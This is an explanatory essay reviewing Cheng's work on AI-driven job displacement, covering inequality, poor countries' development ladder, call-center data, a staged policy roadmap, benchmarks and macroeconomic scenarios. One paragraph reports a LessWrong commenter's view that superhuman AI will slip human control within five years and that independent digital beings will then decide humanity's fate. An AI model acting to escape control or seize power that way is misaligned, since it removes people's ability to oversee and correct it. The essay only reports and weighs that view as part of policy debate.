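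Another reason is unrest, which Cheng lists among the harms that new policies might target. Cheng discussed inequality and unrest again in a January 2026 interview with the Future of Life Institute. The interview also covered how policy could keep workers empowered, and a long-term future in which people's economic security no longer depends on having a job. Cheng's written work doesn't estimate how much inequality or unemployment would cause serious unrest, so this part of the case is a warning with little evidence behind it.

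AI companies also have a commercial reason to replace workers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, told investors in a 2026 filing that its possible markets were worth $28.5 trillion. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* notes that about 80% of that was for business applications, while the world spends only $5–6 trillion on IT and software. It infers that the rest, some $17 trillion, must come from replacing white-collar wages. A company's estimate of its possible market is a sales pitch rather than a forecast of earnings, but it does show what investors are being asked to pay for.

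Threshold 2030 had exposed a shortage of concrete policies, which makes early work more valuable. Cheng expects that voters probably won't support large reforms until they feel a major economic shock, and a government in a crisis tends to use whatever it already has. In 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits partly because old state computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Many people received more than they had earned. Cheng's series was meant to provide better plans in advance, including a program of benefits, retraining and health insurance for workers displaced by AI, modeled on American aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

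Preparing for mass displacement doesn't require confidence that it is coming. Even the 14% chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress in Karger and colleagues' survey is enough to justify designing and testing a benefit system. Adrian Brown, the Windfall Trust's founder, also discussed planning under uncertainty with CSIS. The argument for preparing works well for research and pilot programs, which are cheap, but less well for a large permanent tax or benefit, which could do harm if the shock never came. It also doesn't settle whether AI safety researchers should do the work, because their time has other uses.

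### Would poverty solve itself?

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, thought their time had better uses. He objected that Cheng wasn't taking powerful AI seriously and that only about half of the research agenda was plausibly important if superintelligence was coming. After a private discussion, he guessed that Cheng had in mind a vastly richer world, still under human control, where many people were poor by 2025 standards. He wasn't worried about that world, reasoning that if ending poverty forever cost 0.0001% of global resources, someone would pay for it.

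Cheng's negative income tax for the United States would cost $650 billion a year, about 0.6% of current world output of roughly $110 trillion. The world economy would have to grow about 6,000-fold for that share to fall to 0.0001%, which would take 33 years at 30% growth a year. Stein-Perlman's argument doesn't require such a small share, though. A sixfold increase would bring it down to 0.1%, which would take about seven years at the same growth rate. Cheng's proposals matter most during those years, because people who lose their jobs early on would still need an income.

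Two points in Cheng's essay bear on the objection, though Cheng didn't write them as replies to it. The first is that "powerfully entrenched capitalistic forces" would resist reforms that threatened their interests, and millions or even billions of voters would have to agree on what should replace the old bargain. The second is that workers would have less bargaining power. Together they suggest an answer to Stein-Perlman, which is that even a cheap solution needs someone able and willing to pay for it. Rich countries could already do far more about extreme poverty than they do. But Stein-Perlman's argument doesn't depend on governments or on most rich people. In a world that wealthy, a single generous billionaire might be enough, and political resistance to taxes wouldn't stop a gift.

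Drago offers a stronger version of the answer in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, describing an "intelligence curse" in which those in power have less incentive to invest in people once most production no longer depends on them. They might still keep everyone fed, but a population living on gifts would have little say over how much it received or whether the gifts continued. Some things, such as land near a good city, would also stay scarce and go to whoever could pay most. Ending material poverty would therefore leave much of Cheng's concern about power and inequality in place.

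A second LessWrong commenter expects people to remain fully in control of superhuman AGI for less than five years. After that, independent digital beings would hold more power than humanity, and people would flourish or die depending on what those beings wanted. This disagreement is more basic, because Cheng treats AI as property whose owners keep control and collect the profits. If the commenter is right, tax policy matters little. Cheng's work would still be useful if AI displaced many workers well before it could escape human control, or if control lasted longer than the commenter thinks. Both seem likely enough to take seriously, but anyone who expects a rapid loss of control has good reason to work on that problem first.

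A third reader said there was nothing new to begin, since societies have always revised their social contracts as their economies changed. Cheng's short history of the idea, from protection by the state to education and welfare in the industrial age, somewhat supports this. The dispute is over whether ordinary politics would adapt fast enough, given that workers during Engels' pause waited decades to share in the gains of industrialization.

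On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow criticized Cheng for calling the bargain between workers and society "centuries-old", citing American slavery, indentured servitude and violence by Ford's security men against workers in the twentieth century. Cheng replied with "zero disagreements" and said the real history was far more complicated and violent. Cheng's own comparison with Engels' pause also fits badly with the idea of a fair bargain that goes back centuries.

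The correction makes the bargain look more fragile. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek explains that land was the scarce resource for most of history and people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labor scarce, and AI could make it plentiful again. Workers won much of their present security through unions, strikes and votes, when factories couldn't run without them. Cheng didn't draw this conclusion in the reply to Yarrow, but it supports the argument for acting while employers still need people.

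## Poor countries and a transition in stages, December 2025 to December 2026

Cheng's case for acting while employers still need people was mostly about workers in rich countries. Poor countries have a similar weakness, because low wages are often their main advantage in trade. Cheng turned to them in December 2025 in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, an AI Frontiers essay about the "development ladder". Several countries have grown richer by climbing this ladder from farming to export manufacturing and then to higher-value services and technology.

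The essay's example is South Korea, where output per person was $67 in 1953 and $33,000 in 2020. Cheng calls this a nearly 500-fold increase, but the figures aren't adjusted for inflation. US prices rose almost tenfold over the same period, so the real gain was closer to 50-fold. Korea began with textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and added electronics in the 1980s. Low pay made its first exports competitive. Factory workers then learned skills such as quality control, which they took to other companies or used to start their own. Cheng acknowledges that strong institutions and American support also helped.

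A garment worker paid $3 a day costs a fiftieth as much as an American paid $150, but the saving to a buyer depends on how much of the product's cost is wages. If wages make up 40% of an American factory's costs, a country with almost free labor could undercut it by nearly 40%. If new machines make the old methods uncompetitive and reduce wages to 10% of costs, even free labor would save at most 10%, and shipping or tariffs could cancel that.

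Cheng sees the most immediate danger in digital services, which many governments hoped would let them skip manufacturing as a stage of development. Kenya wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years, and Rwanda has been building internet infrastructure since 2013 to attract foreign firms. These jobs pay two to four times as much as manufacturing. Low wages offer them little protection, because AI can do each extra task for very little money. Cheng cites an expected loss of perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs in India over three years, out of a technology and outsourcing workforce of more than five million.

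Factories could also become too expensive for newcomers. Korea entered textiles with simple machines and used the profits to pay for its next industry. Garment makers increasingly need AI-powered cutting systems, which established producers can afford more easily, so industries that used to move to poorer countries may stay where they are. Some experts Cheng cites think Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years. Specialized machines are a more likely cause than general-purpose robots, which cost far more than $3 a day at 2026 prices.

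Even a country that keeps its exports could gain less know-how from them, because an automated factory trains fewer workers. Cheng concedes it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. Factories have already been using less labor for two decades, and in many countries industrial growth now ends at lower incomes than it did in countries that industrialized earlier. The essay therefore argues more convincingly that AI could worsen an existing problem than that it would create a new one.

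Cheng suggests that poor countries look for niches that need local knowledge and expand health care, education and tourism. Of the three, only tourism reliably earns foreign currency, so health care and education could create jobs without replacing lost exports. Rich countries could tax their AI companies to support displaced workers, but most poor countries have none to tax. Borrowing is a poor substitute, and participants in the global discussions at Partnership on AI's July 2026 workshop were especially wary of loans for countries already deep in debt.

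### Call centers as an early test

Call centers offer the best early test of Cheng's argument about digital services. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year for eight consecutive quarters, after 62 quarterly readings without a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

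In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the worldwide total, because a general slowdown should have affected both. It still doesn't isolate AI, since cost-cutting or better self-service websites could also have reduced these jobs.

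The Philippine industry reports the opposite trend. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites industry figures showing that contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both reports can be right, because the Philippine count covers one country and includes work other than answering calls. Companies may also be moving calls there from richer countries while needing fewer agents overall.

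AI may even encourage such moves. Fortune describes research in which an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that AI could make labor easier to trade across borders in the same way. Poor countries could gain from AI, contrary to Cheng's prediction, for as long as it helps foreign agents more than it replaces them.

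However, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's job growth is slowing, even as its export revenue rises. The industry had hoped to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would take growth of 9.6% a year. Its best-case target is now 2.14 million, which would take about 4% a year. Punongbayan sees the lower target partly as a correction of an overambitious goal, since employment grew by 3.7% in 2025. He also warns that American proposals against offshoring could discourage hiring, so AI would not necessarily be the cause of later job losses.

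Cheng wrote that chatbots could automate much of the call center industry over the next decade. The industry has shrunk by about 2% a year since its peak. At that pace it would lose about a fifth of its jobs in ten years, but the decline has been speeding up. According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8% of call center workers who change jobs in middle-income countries move into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

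### The roadmap of June 2026

Six months after the essay on poor countries, Cheng and the economist Jacob Schaal published a plan for governments, *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026). It starts from a dispute between people who think AI is a normal technology and people who expect it to displace much of the workforce. Cheng and Schaal argue that both sides could be right, one after the other. AI would first resemble earlier automation, then reorganize industries and divide countries, and eventually do most valuable work.

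This is a change from April 2025, when Cheng expected most of the disruption within "years, not decades" and stressed how AGI would differ from earlier machines. Cheng and Schaal now say there will certainly be other jobs for displaced workers in the near term, though these may be hard to get or unattractive. The new position fits the Threshold 2030 forecasts much better. Cheng's long-term prediction has hardly changed.

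The first issue of the *AI Economics Brief*, a newsletter that Cheng and Schaal edit for the Windfall Trust, covered one possible reason for a delay. In a theory by the economist Philip Trammell, automation has large effects only once machines can do most of the tasks in a sequence. As a simple illustration, if AI does a share *s* of a job's steps instantly and a person does the rest, output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the steps doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Years of modest gains could therefore precede a sudden jump.

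### Insurance, taxes and public ownership

For the near term, Cheng and Schaal recommend wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. An American program paid workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose annual pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

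Cheng and Schaal say the program raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. The range appears to come from a study by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, who compared workers old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones who weren't. The figures are probably percentage points, since the study compared how many people in each group had jobs. The age limit makes this good evidence, but only about older workers in an economy with jobs to return to. Wage insurance also can't help a graduate who never gets a first job, because there is no earlier wage to insure.

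The roadmap also cites Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which the government pays part of the wages of employees whose companies cut their hours. The scheme suits a temporary slump better than a permanent loss of work to machines.

Recessions matter because, according to research the roadmap cites, up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession. The study that most closely matches this claim is by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, first circulated in 2012, on routine occupations in the United States. They found that about 90% of the jobs lost in these occupations since the mid-1980s disappeared within a year or so of a recession. Machines can do much routine work, but the study didn't show that automation caused each loss.

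The timing of job losses can also mislead. Suppose automation removes 10,000 routine jobs every year, and economic growth adds 10,000 in good years but none in recessions. All the net losses fall in recessions, even though automation never speeds up. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels later studied 17 developed countries and found that industries more exposed to robots did not regain jobs more slowly after recent recessions. The 90% figure is weak evidence that AI layoffs will come all at once, though it is still a reason to have benefits ready before a downturn.

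In the medium term, Cheng and Schaal expect superstar firms to take more of the growth, and governments that rely on wage taxes to lose revenue. They discuss taxes on consumption, higher rates for the most profitable multinationals, and taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. AI's owners would pay a consumption tax only when they spend, so it would miss profits they put into new data centers. But poor countries could collect it from local customers even if the AI company and its profits were abroad. Governments could also subsidize socially valuable work such as teaching and elderly care. A South Korean program provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021.

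For the long term, the roadmap proposes public ownership of shares in AI companies, and free or subsidized services, such as health care and education, that don't depend on having a job. A fund yielding 4% a year would need $300,000 per person, or about $99 trillion in total, to pay every American the $12,000 a year in Cheng's 2024 essay. Norway's oil fund holds roughly that much per person, but it took three decades of investing and covers a population of under six million. Alaska's fund has usually paid each resident $1,000–2,000 a year. This is why the roadmap, following Autor and Thompson, recommends that governments begin experimenting now.

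Cheng and Schaal argue that ownership would last better than a basic income, which needs continuous political support. That is true of shares people hold personally, but politicians can still change what a state fund pays out, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 by cutting the dividend roughly in half. Some American participants in the July workshop opposed government stakes in AI companies. Universal services drew more support there, partly because the government could expand Medicare and Social Security faster than build new programs.

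### When would one stage end?

Governments have plenty of policies to choose from, but knowing when to use them is harder. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection that runs from help after sudden job losses to measures for an economy that needs little human labor. The roadmap gives no measurable sign that a stage has ended, and its only guidance on dates is a remark that governments should make the medium-term investments in the next decade.

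Cheng and Schaal expect the near term to look ordinary, so low unemployment in 2026 can't refute the long-term prediction. It can't confirm the prediction either, because people who reject it expect the same. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes some people who think AI will displace and assist workers gradually over several decades, and others who think it will create more opportunities than it removes. Neither group has to accept that the roadmap's last stage is coming, so the roadmap's sequence doesn't reconcile their views with Cheng's.

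Some participants in the July workshop proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Triggers would also make the roadmap easier to test. If benefits expanded once unemployment among office workers passed a set level, each year that it stayed below that level would be weak evidence against the forecast.

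### What AI can do at work

Two tests of AI on professional work give very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a person's on tasks from 44 occupations, which take seven hours on average. Tawil reports that in March 2026 the professionals preferred GPT-5.4's answer or called it a tie 83% of the time. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model scored about 47%.

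The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on entire freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but its score would still be 14.6% if the other 22 were counted as failures. Part of the gain came from a second AI agent that checked the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of its rivals.

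The gap between 83% and 16.1% comes largely from the different kinds of work tested. GDPval's tasks are well specified and self-contained, while a freelance project can fail because of one unusable file. Both scores are rising fast, which supports Cheng's expectation that AI will take over longer pieces of work. Neither score measures how many people employers would lay off as a result.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In the November round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects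 of its employees. The models did much of the work, but an employer may still need a person to do the rest, which is consistent with Trammell's theory. However, 11 tasks at one research group are weak evidence about other workplaces, and a company could still cut staff by having fewer people correct AI drafts.

### Young workers and the wider economy

The clearest sign that AI may be displacing workers is among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers through June 2026. Employment of people aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. For example, if jobs in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, those in exposed ones would have fallen by 11%.

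Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly replaces human tasks, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. This fits the roadmap's warning about people at the start of their careers. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. They call their findings descriptive and see no sign of widespread displacement.

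*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop still counts as employed. Unemployment figures would miss this kind of loss, which Cheng and Schaal predict.

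National statistics are even less informative about AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour outside farming had grown 2.1% in a year, close to the average annual rate since 1947. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of national income, which could make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. That fits Cheng's forecast that labor's share would fall, but the decline began decades before ChatGPT, and a boom in profits can lower the share even if AI replaces no workers.

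The model by Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, helps explain why AI would barely show up yet. The extra productivity in the model is roughly

labor share × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

For mid-2026, their lower estimate of the gain gives 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.25%. That is the total effect so far, and ordinary changes in annual growth are much larger. (The 60% is a conventional assumption that isn't comparable with the 49.6%, which leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.) Their three scenarios for 2030 differ mainly in how far these numbers rise:

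| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
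| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The three columns diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the data for 2026 fit all of them, and Korinek and colleagues conclude that they can't rule any out. Unlike the roadmap, though, they name quantities that researchers can track each year, such as how much work AI does and how long displaced workers take to find a job.

In the extreme scenario, manual workers earn much more, because cheap cognitive work makes their labor scarcer and more valuable, and few office workers manage to switch to manual jobs. Cheng had expected displaced office workers to lower pay in those jobs. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reverse the rise in manual pay. Total pay is about the same as it would have been without AI, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers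 of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.
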